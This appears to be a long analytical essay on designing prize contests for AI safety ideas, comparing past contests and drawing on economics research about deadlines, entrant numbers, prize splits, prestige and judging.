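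Patel had tried to make his contest resistant to AI by choosing questions that language models answered badly. He said that a model would offer five plausible answers but lacked the "context and taste" to identify the most important factor. Before the results came out, Ethan Fast set out to test this by collecting a large sample of current models' answers to Patel's questions. He then grouped similar answers and ranked them with Elo scores, a rating system devised for chess. An answer gained points by beating other answers, and gained more for beating strong ones.

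Fast described the experiment in a comment on Dwarkesh Podcast and linked to a page of charts, whose title states his conclusion that language models find the right factors but miss the frame. The models did identify the considerations that mattered, which partly contradicts Patel, but they lacked a way of looking at the question that organised those considerations into an answer. For example, a model asked how AI companies will make money can easily mention cheap competitors and high training costs, but is less likely to mention, as a comparison, a railway that makes its money from shops.

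Patel rewarded Li for that quality. One of the readers who thought a model had written the essay also sensed that Li had given it a novel idea, which the model then spoiled. If that reader is right, Li came up with the framing and had a model write the essay. A funder looking for new ideas could still reasonably pay for such an essay, but an employer would learn only that the author had one good idea, not whether the author could work out its consequences.

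Fast's method has a limit as a guide for organisers, because he measured what a model writes when someone simply asks it the question. A determined entrant can suggest a frame, ask for twenty versions, and submit the best. The ranking also depends on who or what compares the answers. Choosing a question that a model answers badly without help therefore keeps out only the entries made with the least effort, and it may not do so for long, since the next model may answer the question well.

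Another reader advised Patel to run every entry through an AI detector and discard those that scored above some threshold. This would save a lot of reading, but it would also reject honest writers whose style resembles a machine's. The detector also couldn't distinguish an entrant who used a model to tidy up an original argument from one who had no argument.

A better approach is to read less text at first and then work directly with the entrant. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and relations between the United States and China, used a contest in 2026 to find new research and recruit staff. Entrants began with a paragraph on each of up to three ideas. The editors promised feedback and $250 for each idea they liked, and entrants then had a few weeks to carry it out for a share of $50,000. This format would also work as a defence against machine-written entries, though ChinaTalk did not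 present it as one, because a paragraph takes seconds to read and the editors can see how an entrant responds to criticism. A model could help entrants write those responses too, so an employer would still want to talk to the finalists.

Organisers can also reward skill with AI. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) asked entrants for the best methods of using AI to build trustworthy collections of knowledge, tested on real cases, and announced over $200,000 in awards in October 2026. Entrants had no reason to hide their use of a model, because the judges needed to see how they had used it.

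## The question, the time allowed and the people who enter

Peter Gebauer complained that earlier contests were too short, too broad and aimed too much at inexperienced people. The main contests for AI safety ideas compare as follows on those three points.

| Contest | Question | Time allowed | Intended entrants | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Any new work on alignment | 8 weeks | Anyone, including experts | over 40 |
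| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | The same | 2½ months | The same | from 12 participants |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | The same | 5½ months | The same | 10 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize | One problem, with a list of counterexamples | About 6 weeks | Possible recruits, experienced or not | 197 |
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | Short arguments that AI risk matters | Under 3 months | Anyone | over 800 |
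| Inverse Scaling Prize | Tasks at which larger models do worse | About 4 months | Anyone able to test a language model | 99 |
| AI Alignment Awards | Two open problems | Over 5 months | Mainly newcomers | 118 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Two probabilities | Under 12 weeks, or over 8 months for essays begun for the Future Fund | Anyone with arguments new to the staff | 135 |
| Wisdom and philosophy competition | Over 20 questions in four groups | A few months | Anyone, including academics | 90 |
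| Dwarkesh Patel's blog prize | Four questions | Under 6 weeks | Possible recruits, expert or not | over 600 |

Contests with short windows still attracted many entries. The two that lasted about six weeks received 197 and over 600, while the two longest received 10 and 118. The short windows probably did not cause the higher numbers, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Patel were both looking for people to hire, and Patel already had a large audience.

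Most pairs of contests in the table differ in too many ways to compare. The ELK prize and the AI Alignment Awards both set hard alignment problems in 2022 and aimed to find new researchers, but the ELK prize required a strategy that survived every published counterexample, while the Awards required 500 words. They also had different judges and paid different amounts per entry. Comparing the ELK prize with the AI Alignment Prize doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either, because the ELK prize offered far more money and the field had grown between the two contests. Patel's contest and the wisdom competition were both broad, but language models had made essays much easier to write in the two years between them.

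The last two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize come closest to a fair test of whether more time helps, because little else changed between them. More than doubling the time allowed attracted no more entrants, but the organisers paid out twice as much, so the extra time may have improved the entries. No two rounds are as comparable for testing the breadth of the question or the choice of intended entrants, so the evidence on those two complaints has to come mostly from research on other contests.

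### A precise question or a vague one

Research on contests in industry mostly favours precise questions. The company InnoCentive posts firms' research problems online and lets anyone try to solve them for a prize. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems, from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page problem statement, which included the criteria a solution had to meet. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 30%.

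Jeppesen and Lakhani consider a clear problem statement and clear criteria essential to this way of solving problems. A precisely stated problem can still be very hard. The firm has to understand how the problem it posts fits into the rest of its project, but it need not have any idea how to solve that problem.

Gebauer's question about how the world might get safely through the arrival of AGI is harder to divide into separate parts. For example, a plan for keeping AI models secure depends on what governments will do, which may depend on how quickly AI improves. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, consider highly complex problems unsuitable for contests if the connections between the parts are poorly defined, because coordinating the work would cost too much. Gebauer's option of supplying one missing part of a published plan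 is closer to what they recommend than his option of writing a whole plan.

Their mathematical model also shows how vagueness can weaken effort. In a contest for new ideas, they suppose that entrants are equally able, that each sends one entry, and that nobody knows the organiser's taste in advance. If the organiser sets the most profitable prize, each entrant's effort is proportional to

(n − 1) / (u × n²),

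where n is the number of entrants and u measures how unpredictable the organiser's taste is. If taste becomes twice as unpredictable, each entrant does half as much work, because more of the result depends on luck.

Wildeford thinks organisers often believe they have explained what they want when they have not, so entrants waste their time and are disappointed. He advises organisers to spend a lot of time at the start working out what they want and how they will judge entries.

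A commenter under Wildeford's notes took the opposite view and wanted criteria to be as vague as possible. The commenter would rather offer money for the best forum post than for the best one that meets a list of conditions. The commenter argued that people have valuable ideas an organiser would not know to ask for, so they should write up whatever they find most interesting. Every condition makes them compromise, and the commenter suspected that, at least in some circumstances, the damage grows exponentially with each added condition. In an invented example, if someone's best idea has an even chance of meeting each of three unrelated conditions, it will meet all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the organiser gets a worse idea or nothing.

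The commenter's advice suits a contest that collects ideas people already have, such as Scott Garrabrant's unfinished *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which no organiser would have known to ask for. A precise question is better at prompting new work, as the ELK prize did, but it can also lead to repetition.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a broad question can have clear criteria. An organiser can leave the topic open and still tell entrants how the judges will choose, for example by listing existing pieces that would have won. Open Philanthropy did nearly the opposite when it asked two exact questions but kept the judges' names secret. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, effort falls because the judges' taste is unpredictable, and an exact question does not fix that. Gebauer's complaint about breadth is therefore strongest against contests whose entrants cannot tell what would impress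 the judges.

### Hours and deadlines

Whether a contest is too short depends on how many hours a good entry takes and how many hours a week the entrant can spare. The InnoCentive solvers who answered Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey had spent 43 hours on average, with winners spending 112 and the others 33. The extra hours did not necessarily cause the wins, because some winners may have put in more time after seeing that they were making progress.

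Most estimates for AI safety and similar contests are closer to the losers' figure. A commenter on Wildeford's notes guessed that an average entry to the Cause Exploration Prize, Open Philanthropy's contest for new causes to fund, took about 27 hours. Holden Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the ELK prize. But a member of the LessWrong team thought an entry with a real chance of winning the AI Alignment Prize would take about a month.

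Someone working full time can put in the 112 hours that an InnoCentive winner used in under three weeks. Someone with ten spare hours a week needs eleven weeks, and someone with five needs more than five months. The ELK prize's six weeks were therefore plenty for a full-time researcher, but gave a person with ten spare hours a week only about half of the 112 hours. Open Philanthropy's window of nearly twelve weeks and the three months Gebauer proposed were both just long enough for that person.

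InnoCentive allowed more time. Half of its problems stayed open for at least 108 days, and the winning solutions arrived after 84 days on average. Most of these problems required a practical demonstration as well as a written solution, so essays should not need quite as long. Gebauer's complaint still seems fair for people who would have to write in their spare time.

A shorter window also favours people who have already started, so more of the prize money is likely to go to existing work. Nearly three quarters of the winners in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey said they had relied at least partly on solutions that they or others had developed earlier. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's prizewinning paper is a likely example from AI safety.

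A few more weeks can greatly increase the number of entries. If ARC had closed the ELK contest after its first round, it might have received fewer than a sixth of the 197 proposals, although an earlier deadline would have led some people to submit sooner.

But more time does not help if people have little reason to enter, as the modest turnout for the AI Alignment Awards suggests. A long contest is also easy to forget.

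### What extra rivals do

More entrants also mean more unpaid work. The commenter who guessed 27 hours per entry estimated that the 143 entries and the judging took about two years of full-time work in total. One reader thought this was reasonable for something as important as finding new causes. Another thought most of the value came from having many people with different perspectives do the work, which one person employed for two years could not have matched.

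Each extra entrant also lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Earlier economists concluded that an organiser should limit entry, perhaps to two competitors, so that each has a good reason to work hard. In Terwiesch and Xu's formula, each person's effort also falls as entry grows, by nearly three quarters when the field goes from 10 entrants to 40 and by more than nine tenths when it goes from 10 to 200.

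They still favour open entry when the organiser cares only about the best idea. In their model of contests for ideas, each extra entry is another chance to match the organiser's taste, and this outweighs the lost effort. For work that depends mainly on expertise, open entry is best if entrants' expertise varies enough compared with what extra effort can add. If the organiser cares only about the average entry, open entry is a mistake for both kinds of contest.

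The model also gives a reason to limit the number of entrants. Each new entry adds less than the one before, so when each extra entrant takes some of the organiser's money or time, there is a best number to aim for. Terwiesch and Xu had the cost of finding entrants in mind, but the same reasoning applies to the hours judges spend reading.

*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a later paper in the same journal, corrects mistakes in this theory. Terwiesch and Xu had argued that when entrants differ in expertise, all of them work less hard as more people enter. The later paper shows that some of the most expert entrants may work harder, because more rivals raise the standard they have to beat. It concludes that open entry is the best choice more often than earlier research had suggested.

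Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the effect of extra rivals on TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular contests, several hundred programmers typically have 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divides them into groups of up to 20, called rooms, and each person competes mainly against others in the same room. Some people register but don't turn up, so one room might have 15 competitors and another 20 for reasons unrelated to the problems. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while allowing for competitors' past ratings. Their data covered 645 problems between 2001 and 2007 and included 9,661 results, each for one room on one problem.

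The overall average score was 283, and each additional rival lowered a room's average by about 4.6 points. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

The effect depended on how uncertain the problem was, which Boudreau and colleagues measured by the number of areas of knowledge it drew on. Problems from a single area usually have a standard method. One asked about building a bridge of overlapping playing cards out from the edge of a table, and 82% of the answers were correct. People are less sure where to start on problems that combine several areas. Of the 338 people who opened one such problem, about scoring chances in a basketball game, only 47 solved it.

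| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On the more uncertain problems, extra rivals lowered the average score slightly but raised the best score. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would add about 11 points to the best score, which averaged 314 across all problems. In their Rethink Priorities review, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) similarly conclude that participants try harder when there are fewer of them, but that a particularly good solution is then less likely.

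Most questions in AI safety are far more uncertain than a 75-minute programming problem, so this result favours open contests. But nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and a computer scored their work, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when 200 people send essays instead of 10. It also covers only people who had already decided to compete, so data like these would not include the people who gave up on the AI Alignment Prize after seeing the winners.

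### Ten experts or two hundred newcomers

To estimate when many newcomers can produce a better entry than a few experts, we can calculate how much the best entry improves as the number of entries grows. If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 entries is on average 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 40 is 2.16 above it, and the best of 200 is 2.75 above it. Increasing the number of entries from 10 to 200 therefore less than doubles the distance between the best entry and the average one.

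Let the experts' mean be 0 and the newcomers' mean be 1.5 lower, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best of 10 experts then scores 1.54 on average. The best of 200 newcomers scores

−1.5 + 2.75 = 1.25,

so the experts produce the better entry, and the judges have only a twentieth as much to read.

The result reverses if newcomers vary sufficiently more than experts. With 200 newcomers, the best newcomer outscores the best expert once the newcomers' standard deviation exceeds about 1.1. The best newcomer scores about 1.9 if the standard deviation is 1.25, and about 2.6 if it is 1.5. With only 40 newcomers, the standard deviation has to exceed about 1.4. A fairly small difference in spread can determine which group produces the best entry, and nobody has measured the spread in an AI safety contest.

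Newcomers may well vary more, since experts have usually read the same papers and learned to avoid the same mistakes. Jeppesen and Lakhani found some evidence that people from outside a field have an advantage. They asked InnoCentive's solvers to rate, from 1 to 7, how far a problem lay outside their expertise, and each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. They describe a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem with principles of electromagnetism. Women were 23.4% more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted that women would do better because science has often excluded them from its inner circles, which may lead them to approach problems differently.

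This evidence is not very strong. Solvers judged their own distance from the problem, the effect of that distance was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, and only seven of the 39 winners in the survey were women. The firms had also failed with familiar methods, so they may have been especially willing to reward unfamiliar ones.

These outsiders were also highly educated. About 65% of the solvers surveyed had doctorates, and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Solvers with fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win, which suggests that knowing one subject well helped.

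Several winners of AI safety contests were outsiders of this sort. Elliott Thornley applied decision theory to the shutdown problem, Basil Halperin and his co-authors used interest rates to study when AGI will arrive, and Sam Marks came to ELK from mathematics. These examples show that an organiser can look beyond the field without aiming at people who have never done research. They don't show that outsiders do better, since established alignment researchers won prizes too. If "inexperienced" means new to AI safety, Gebauer's complaint would have discouraged organisers from seeking out some of the best entrants.

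The calculation assumes that entries are independent, which favours the larger group. If 200 newcomers have only 40 different ideas between them, and the standard deviation is 1, the best idea scores about 0.7 instead of 1.25. Many of the ELK winners converged on similar ideas, and entrants who all consult the same language model may converge even more.

Judges also have to recognise the best entry. Suppose their scores are typically wrong by one standard deviation. The entry they rank first among the 10 experts then has a true value of about 1.1 on average. Among 200 newcomers with a standard deviation of 1.25, the top-ranked entry has a true value of about 1.2, so most of the newcomers' advantage disappears. Accurate judging therefore matters more to an organiser who expects hundreds of entries from newcomers than to one who invites ten experts.

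An organiser can admit both groups. The best entry from a mixed field will be at least as good as the best from either group alone, as long as neither group discourages the other. TopCoder puts newcomers and lower-rated programmers in a separate division, and it keeps its rooms small partly to make the competition less intimidating. A separate division might have kept some discouraged newcomers in the AI Alignment Prize.

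Terwiesch and Xu suggest holding two rounds. Many people do a little work in the first, and a few of the best go on to a second, where each has a good chance of winning and so a reason to work hard. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards planned something similar.

Publishing entries also affects who takes part. One commenter under Wildeford's notes was more willing to enter contests that kept entries private, because publishing something poor could harm their reputation and self-esteem more than a prize would make up for. Another replied that people with less of a reputation might enter mainly for the status they could gain. An organiser who publishes every entry may therefore attract mostly people with little reputation to lose, even when asking for experts. Publishing only the finalists' or winners' entries, as Gebauer suggested, could bring in more experienced people without turning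 beginners away.

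## Prize money, prestige and judges

Someone deciding whether to enter a contest can do a simple sum:

expected gain = chance of winning × prize − hours of work × value of an hour.

One reader guessed that an essay for Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize would take 27 hours. If the writer values their time at $50 an hour, that work is worth $1,350. To break even, they need a 2.7% chance of winning a $50,000 prize or a 13.5% chance of winning a $10,000 one.

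Entrants cannot know their chances of winning in advance. After the contest, anyone can divide the prize money by the number of entries to get the average payout per entry.

| Contest | Paid out | Entries | Average per entry | Entries that won money | Largest prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | $20,000 | 10 | $2,000 | 40% | $7,500 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | 135 | $1,670 | 4% | $50,000 |
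| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize | $274,000 | 197 | $1,390 | 28% | $20,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | about $66,000 | 118 | $560 | about 10% | $16,000 |
| Wisdom and philosophy competition | $25,000 | 90 | $280 | 16% | $7,000 |
| Dwarkesh Patel's blog prize | $20,000 | over 600 | about $33 | under 1% | $10,000 |

If every entry took 27 hours of work, worth $1,350 at $50 an hour, only the first three contests paid the average entrant at least that much, and the ELK prize barely did. Patel asked for at most 1,000 words, which might take ten hours, but the average entrant would still have received only $33 for $500 of work.

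The historian Zorina Khan found that competitors together spend more than the prize is worth, and this seems to hold for large modern prizes too. Kudymowa and colleagues at Rethink Priorities collected examples such as the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which paid $10 million and drew at least $100 million of spending from competitors and their backers. Their best guess was that a large inducement prize typically draws spending of two to ten times its value, although they had not checked the figures behind this. By the same measure, Open Philanthropy's 135 entrants did about $180,000 of work for $225,000 in prize money, while Patel's entrants did about $300,000 of work for $20,000.

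### Why the average misleads

Hardly anyone who enters a prize contest receives the average payout. The AI Worldviews Contest paid an average of $1,670 per entry, but 129 of the 135 entries earned nothing and the other six earned between $25,000 and $50,000. The chances of winning were also far from equal. If only 20 entrants had a real chance, their entries would have earned $11,250 each on average and the rest nothing, so a newcomer who relied on the overall average would have been badly misled.

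The average also depends on how many people enter, which nobody knows while the contest is open. The fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize has the highest average in the table because so few people took part. If the organisers had advertised $2,000 per entry, many more people would have entered and the average would have fallen. In contests that allow several entries per person, the average understates what each person earned.

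Wildeford, in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, advised organisers to calculate the expected value for participants and offer a large enough prize. The proposal in *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* looks weak by this test. Peter Gebauer expected about 100 entries, and his smallest prize fund was $15,000 to $25,000, so the average entry would have earned $150 to $250. If each entry took 27 hours, which seems low for a plan to get the world safely through the arrival of AGI, that would be less than $10 an hour. His largest fund would have paid an average of $600 to $1,000 per entry.

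Wildeford recommended that organisers also be open to raising the prizes after seeing the entries. Such an increase can only attract people to a later contest. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize tripled the money in their first round, but the second round drew slightly fewer entries.

### Entrants who cannot afford to lose

Wildeford pointed out that a good expected value is not enough, because people are not risk-neutral about their own money and shouldn't be. Many also lack the savings to work unpaid until the results come out.

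Suppose someone has $6,000 in savings and would spend $3,000 of it on living costs while writing an entry. One contest offers a 10% chance of $50,000, and another offers a 50% chance of $10,000. Either way, the expected gain after living costs is $2,000. But if this person cares about the percentage change in their savings, so that doubling them feels as good as halving them feels bad, entering the first contest is as attractive as having about $4,000 for certain, and entering the second is as attractive as having about $6,200. Since they already have $6,000, they should enter only the second.

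A contest with one large prize favours people who already have savings or a salary, because someone with $200,000 in the bank can more easily risk winning nothing. These are often established researchers who would have done the work anyway. One reader of Wildeford's notes said they had considered entering several contests but didn't, partly because of money and partly because obligations to other people felt more pressing than doing something fun.

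Wildeford suggested that organisers evaluate promising people in advance and give them some money to start, and that they offer smaller prizes for reaching milestones. ChinaTalk did something similar in 2026 when it promised $250 for each short proposal its editors liked. Such payments make a contest more like a grant, since the organiser has to choose people before seeing the finished work. Entrants also learn early whether they have understood the question. Wildeford warned that organisers often wrongly believe they have made their wishes clear. An entrant who misreads those wishes is much less likely to win and, without early payments, finds out only after finishing the work.

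### One prize or many

Economists have studied how to divide prize money since 1902, when the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between first and second place. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) worked out the best split for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort.

In the model, each contestant knows their own ability but not anyone else's. Whoever puts in the most effort gets the first prize, the next gets the second, and so on. All contestants expend their effort whether they win or lose.

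If the organiser moves money from the first prize to the second, the strongest contestants work less, because winning pays less and they were unlikely to come second. Weaker contestants work harder, because they have a better chance of second place than of first. The overall effect depends on how quickly the work gets harder as contestants do more of it.

Splitting the prize money leads the ablest contestants to work less and the others to work more. If each extra hour is no harder to spare than the last, the ablest cut their effort by more than the others add, so the organiser should put all the money into one prize. If each extra hour is harder to spare than the last, weaker contestants can add effort easily, while the ablest, who already work more, respond less to a change in the prize. When the difficulty rises steeply enough, two or more prizes are best. This is probably the more realistic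 case for people who write in their spare time, since the first few evenings are easy to give up and later ones mean losing sleep or time with family.

Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three contestants and at most two prizes. Each contestant's burden rises with the square of their effort, and the same effort is twice as burdensome for the least able contestant possible as for the most able. The organiser gets the most total effort by giving about 63% of the money to the winner and 37% to the runner-up.

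Their formulas also show that dividing the money this way raises total effort by about 4% compared with a single prize. But the ablest possible contestant works about 25% less, and the highest of the three efforts is about 12% lower on average. If effort determines quality, an organiser who wants the best possible entry should therefore prefer a single prize, even in this example, where splitting the money increases total effort. *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Yoon, 2014) treats total effort and the highest effort as separate aims.

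The model assumes that contestants care only about their expected gain, so it leaves out the risk that worried Wildeford. Moldovanu and Sela suspected that several prizes would be best if contestants disliked risk enough, but did not prove it. The model also fixes the number of contestants, so it cannot show whether offering more prizes would attract more contestants, which is what Gebauer wanted smaller prizes to do.

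Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared the two schemes directly in a software contest run with a large life sciences company. Some participants competed for one prize, and others for the same total shared among the ten best entries. The single prize led to significantly more novel work without reducing average output, and it increased output among teams. NBER's summary of the experiment, *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), attributes the novelty to greater risk-taking. This makes sense, because a safe, competent entry can easily place in the top ten but will rarely come first.

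Kudymowa and colleagues concluded from this experiment and two other studies that winner-take-all is probably better for a single contest. For a series, they recommended several prizes, because one of the studies, which combined an online experiment with data on 260 contests, found that a single prize discouraged people who had won nothing from trying hard in the next contest. The researchers had relatively low confidence in their advice on prize design, since it came from a few small experiments. The AI Alignment Prize gave several prizes in every round and still lost most of its entrants, so dividing the money is not enough to prevent discouragement.

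This advice seems to contradict Gebauer, who wanted "lots of smaller prizes to reward many types of valuable submissions". But in all three of his budgets, the winner gets more than half the money. An honourable mention pays $500, less than half the $1,350 that 27 hours of work would cost at $50 an hour. Payments like these might encourage entrants who don't win to try again, but few people would write a plan just to get one.

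Most of the remaining conflict comes from different aims. A company that needs one piece of software can use only the best entry, so it loses little if the second-best is much worse. A funder that wants to find flaws in its thinking can use every sound objection. If ten essays each raise a different one, a single prize for the best essay gives the other nine entrants too little reason to write.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised to pay for every proposal that met its standard, instead of splitting a fixed sum. One entrant's success did not directly reduce another's prize, so people had no reason to stay away because someone better had entered, unless that person had the same idea first. But the organiser of such a contest cannot know the final cost in advance, and ARC ended up paying many people for similar ideas. A funder with a fixed budget would need to set a limit or pay less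 for an idea that several people sent in.

The experiment's finding on novelty still matters to funders who want many ideas, because they especially want unfamiliar ones. Twenty equal prizes for respectable essays will probably attract respectable essays with few unfamiliar ideas. A sensible compromise is to offer modest payments for any useful new point and a much larger prize for one that changes the funder's plans. The funder would withhold the larger prize if nobody earned it. ARC's rules came close to this.

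### What medals did for English farm machinery

Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the size of a cash prize and the amount of innovation, and concluded that prestige is the stronger incentive. But their six studies disagreed. Four found that medals or other non-monetary rewards mattered more than money, while others found that money helped. One of the four was a long case study of the Google Lunar X Prize and two similar contests. It found that entrants cared more about visibility, the chance to take part and the future market than about the cash, although the cash helped publicize the prize.

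The most detailed evidence comes from the annual competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines them. Each year the Society chose the kinds of machine that most needed improvement and announced cash prizes and medals a year ahead. Its engineers tested harvesting machines on working farms and used an instrument designed to measure the force needed to pull each plough. The judges then published detailed reports.

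Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. They sorted the machines into categories and compared years in which the Society offered more money or medals for a category with years in which it offered less. They also counted patents to find out whether the prizes led to inventions as well as entries. The years from 1856 to 1872 are the most useful for this, because the Society then rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule and so could not move them to whatever inventors were already excited about.

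| Change in the announced prizes | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money in total | +7% | less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% |
| Twice as many cash prizes of the same average value | +23% | no clear effect |

Medals look very good value in this table, since the Society could strike one for much less than it would cost to double the prize money. But the Society often offered extra cash with a gold medal, and when Brunt and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect of gold medals on entrants shrank and was no longer statistically significant in their main comparison. There was also no clear link between the prizes and the number of patents over the whole century, although one did appear in the rotation years.

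The last row is relevant to the dispute about dividing the money. Larger cash prizes were associated with slightly fewer entrants once the researchers controlled for the number of prizes. Combined with the estimate for the number of prizes, this implies that dividing the same sum into twice as many prizes was associated with over a quarter more entrants. This supports Gebauer's view that many small prizes persuade people to enter, but it doesn't show that they improve the best entry. The Society may also have offered more prizes for the kinds of machine that already interested more inventors, which could explain some of the association.

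On average, a cash prize from the Society was only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the manufacturers unanimously complained that prizes did not cover their costs. They kept entering because farmers trusted the Society's tests, so a medal helped to sell machines. Alignment researchers have nothing similar to sell. For them, the closest equivalent benefit is a line on a CV, which Wildeford counts among the advantages of prizes, but it helps only if employers or funders respect the contest.

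In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas preferred patents to the Royal Society of Arts' prizes, despite the prestige. Its rules may explain the difference from the agricultural society. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both. An organiser who wants established researchers to enter should therefore let them publish their entries elsewhere, as AI Alignment Awards did with conference papers, so that they don't have to choose between a prize and a publication.

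### Prestige for a new contest

A new contest has no prestige to offer, and Vladimir Slepnev thought prestige was the main thing the AI Alignment Prize lacked. Money does not reliably bring prestige. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a McKinsey analysis that found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often people mentioned it online.

Publicity can cost far more than the prize. Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, told McKinsey that a sponsor might expect a $50,000 prize to cost $60,000 or $75,000 a year to run, when the real cost could be $500,000. That figure includes publicizing the prize and persuading people to apply. AI safety is a small field with a few popular forums, so announcing a prize on them costs almost nothing. Reaching economists or machine learning researchers who never read those forums is much harder.

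Prestigious judges can make a contest more prestigious, which is why Gebauer put them first among his remedies for a lack of entries. This works only if the intended entrants respect the judges. The four judges of AI Alignment Awards impressed people within the alignment community but put off some academics outside it. A well-known host such as Patel can also add prestige.

A contest can also earn prestige by refusing to reward poor work. The agricultural society awarded only 13 of the 16 gold medals it announced. In 1877, it offered one for a machine to bind sheaves of corn, but the judges withheld it because no entry worked well enough. The next year, they gave it to an improved version of a machine that had failed. Manufacturers could accept this because everyone could see whether a machine tied its sheaves. An essay contest that withholds its main prize will look stingy or dishonest unless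 entrants knew the standard beforehand.

Established prizes can have large effects. The study that most impressed Kudymowa and colleagues covered 405 scientific recognition prizes and about 11,000 research topics. In the five to ten years after a topic won a prize, it had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than similar topics. Kudymowa and colleagues thought the study came close to showing that the prizes caused this growth. But it covered prizes that scientists already recognised, so it is a poor guide to a contest in its first year.

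Prestige also depends on scarcity. After scientists won a well-known medical research appointment, others working on the same topics received fewer citations, except in neglected fields, where the extra attention the winner attracted made up for the loss. A reader of Wildeford's notes suggested that a community has limited attention for prizes, so each new one takes some from the rest. Naming fifty winners may encourage them all, but employers will learn little from seeing the prize on a CV.

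### The hours judges spend

Judges are often the scarcest resource in a contest, because the people best able to recognise a good idea are also best able to produce one. Gebauer allowed 150 hours for screening 100 entries, which would have cost $7,500, or between 30% and 50% of his smallest prize fund. A reader of Wildeford's notes guessed that judging each entry to the Cause Exploration Prize took 1.4 hours in total, but thought it could have taken anywhere from half an hour to four hours.

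If the judges in Gebauer's larger budgets read every entry again after the screening, the two stages would take 375 to 525 hours. A faster screening that passes only the best entries to the judges could save most of that time. One reader who spends ten minutes on each of 100 entries needs about 17 hours. Three judges who each spend 45 minutes on each of the best 25 need another 56 hours, for a total of about 73.

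A hurried reader might throw out the best entry because it is strange or badly written. A second reader could look through the rejected entries and rescue any that seem worth a proper reading, which would add only about 12 hours. Gebauer also asked for a summary of 200 to 400 words and a statement of the plan's weak points. Both would help a screener see quickly whether an entry has an argument worth following.

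More judges make the choice more reliable, but each adds less than the last. Suppose the quality of 100 entries follows a bell curve, and each judge's score is typically wrong by as much as the entries vary. The best entry is then about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The true quality of the entry a single judge ranks first is, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above average. This rises to about 2.2 with three judges and 2.3 with five. Going from one judge to three is well worth the time, but the fourth and fifth judges would usually do more good by reading something else.

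Averaging judges' scores corrects their mistakes only if the mistakes differ. If all the judges overlook the same weak step because they share a background, averaging will not help. Three judges from different fields can therefore be more reliable than five colleagues, if each understands the question well enough to judge it.

The agricultural society discouraged frivolous entries by charging non-members five shillings to enter, perhaps £20 in today's money. It refunded the fee if the judges considered the entry new, whether or not it worked. An essay contest could do the same to deter people from submitting dozens of machine-written essays. But even a small fee would put off some students and people who cannot easily pay from abroad, and a serious entrant with a familiar idea would resent losing it. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, an organiser who offers a single prize does best to charge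 no fee, but their model does not count the judges' time.

### Rubrics and scores

Gebauer proposed a standard rubric (a list of criteria with marks for each), with two judges for each finalist and an adjustment for judges who mark more harshly than others. This would have answered one of Khan's complaints, that historical prize committees often made inconsistent and unexplained decisions.

The adjustment compares each score with the judge's average and how much that judge's scores typically vary. Suppose one judge's scores average 7 and typically vary by 1, while another's average 5 and vary by 2. An 8 from the first judge is above average by that judge's typical variation. An 8 from the second is above average by one and a half times the typical variation, so it counts for more. But if the first judge read a much better set of essays, the adjustment would unfairly lower their scores. With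 only a few finalists, it is safer for every judge to read all of them.

Rubrics also help entrants if the organiser publishes them before the deadline. Writing one forces the organiser to decide what matters. If two colleagues apply a draft differently, entrants may misunderstand it too. Testing the rubric on a few existing essays before the contest opens would take an afternoon.

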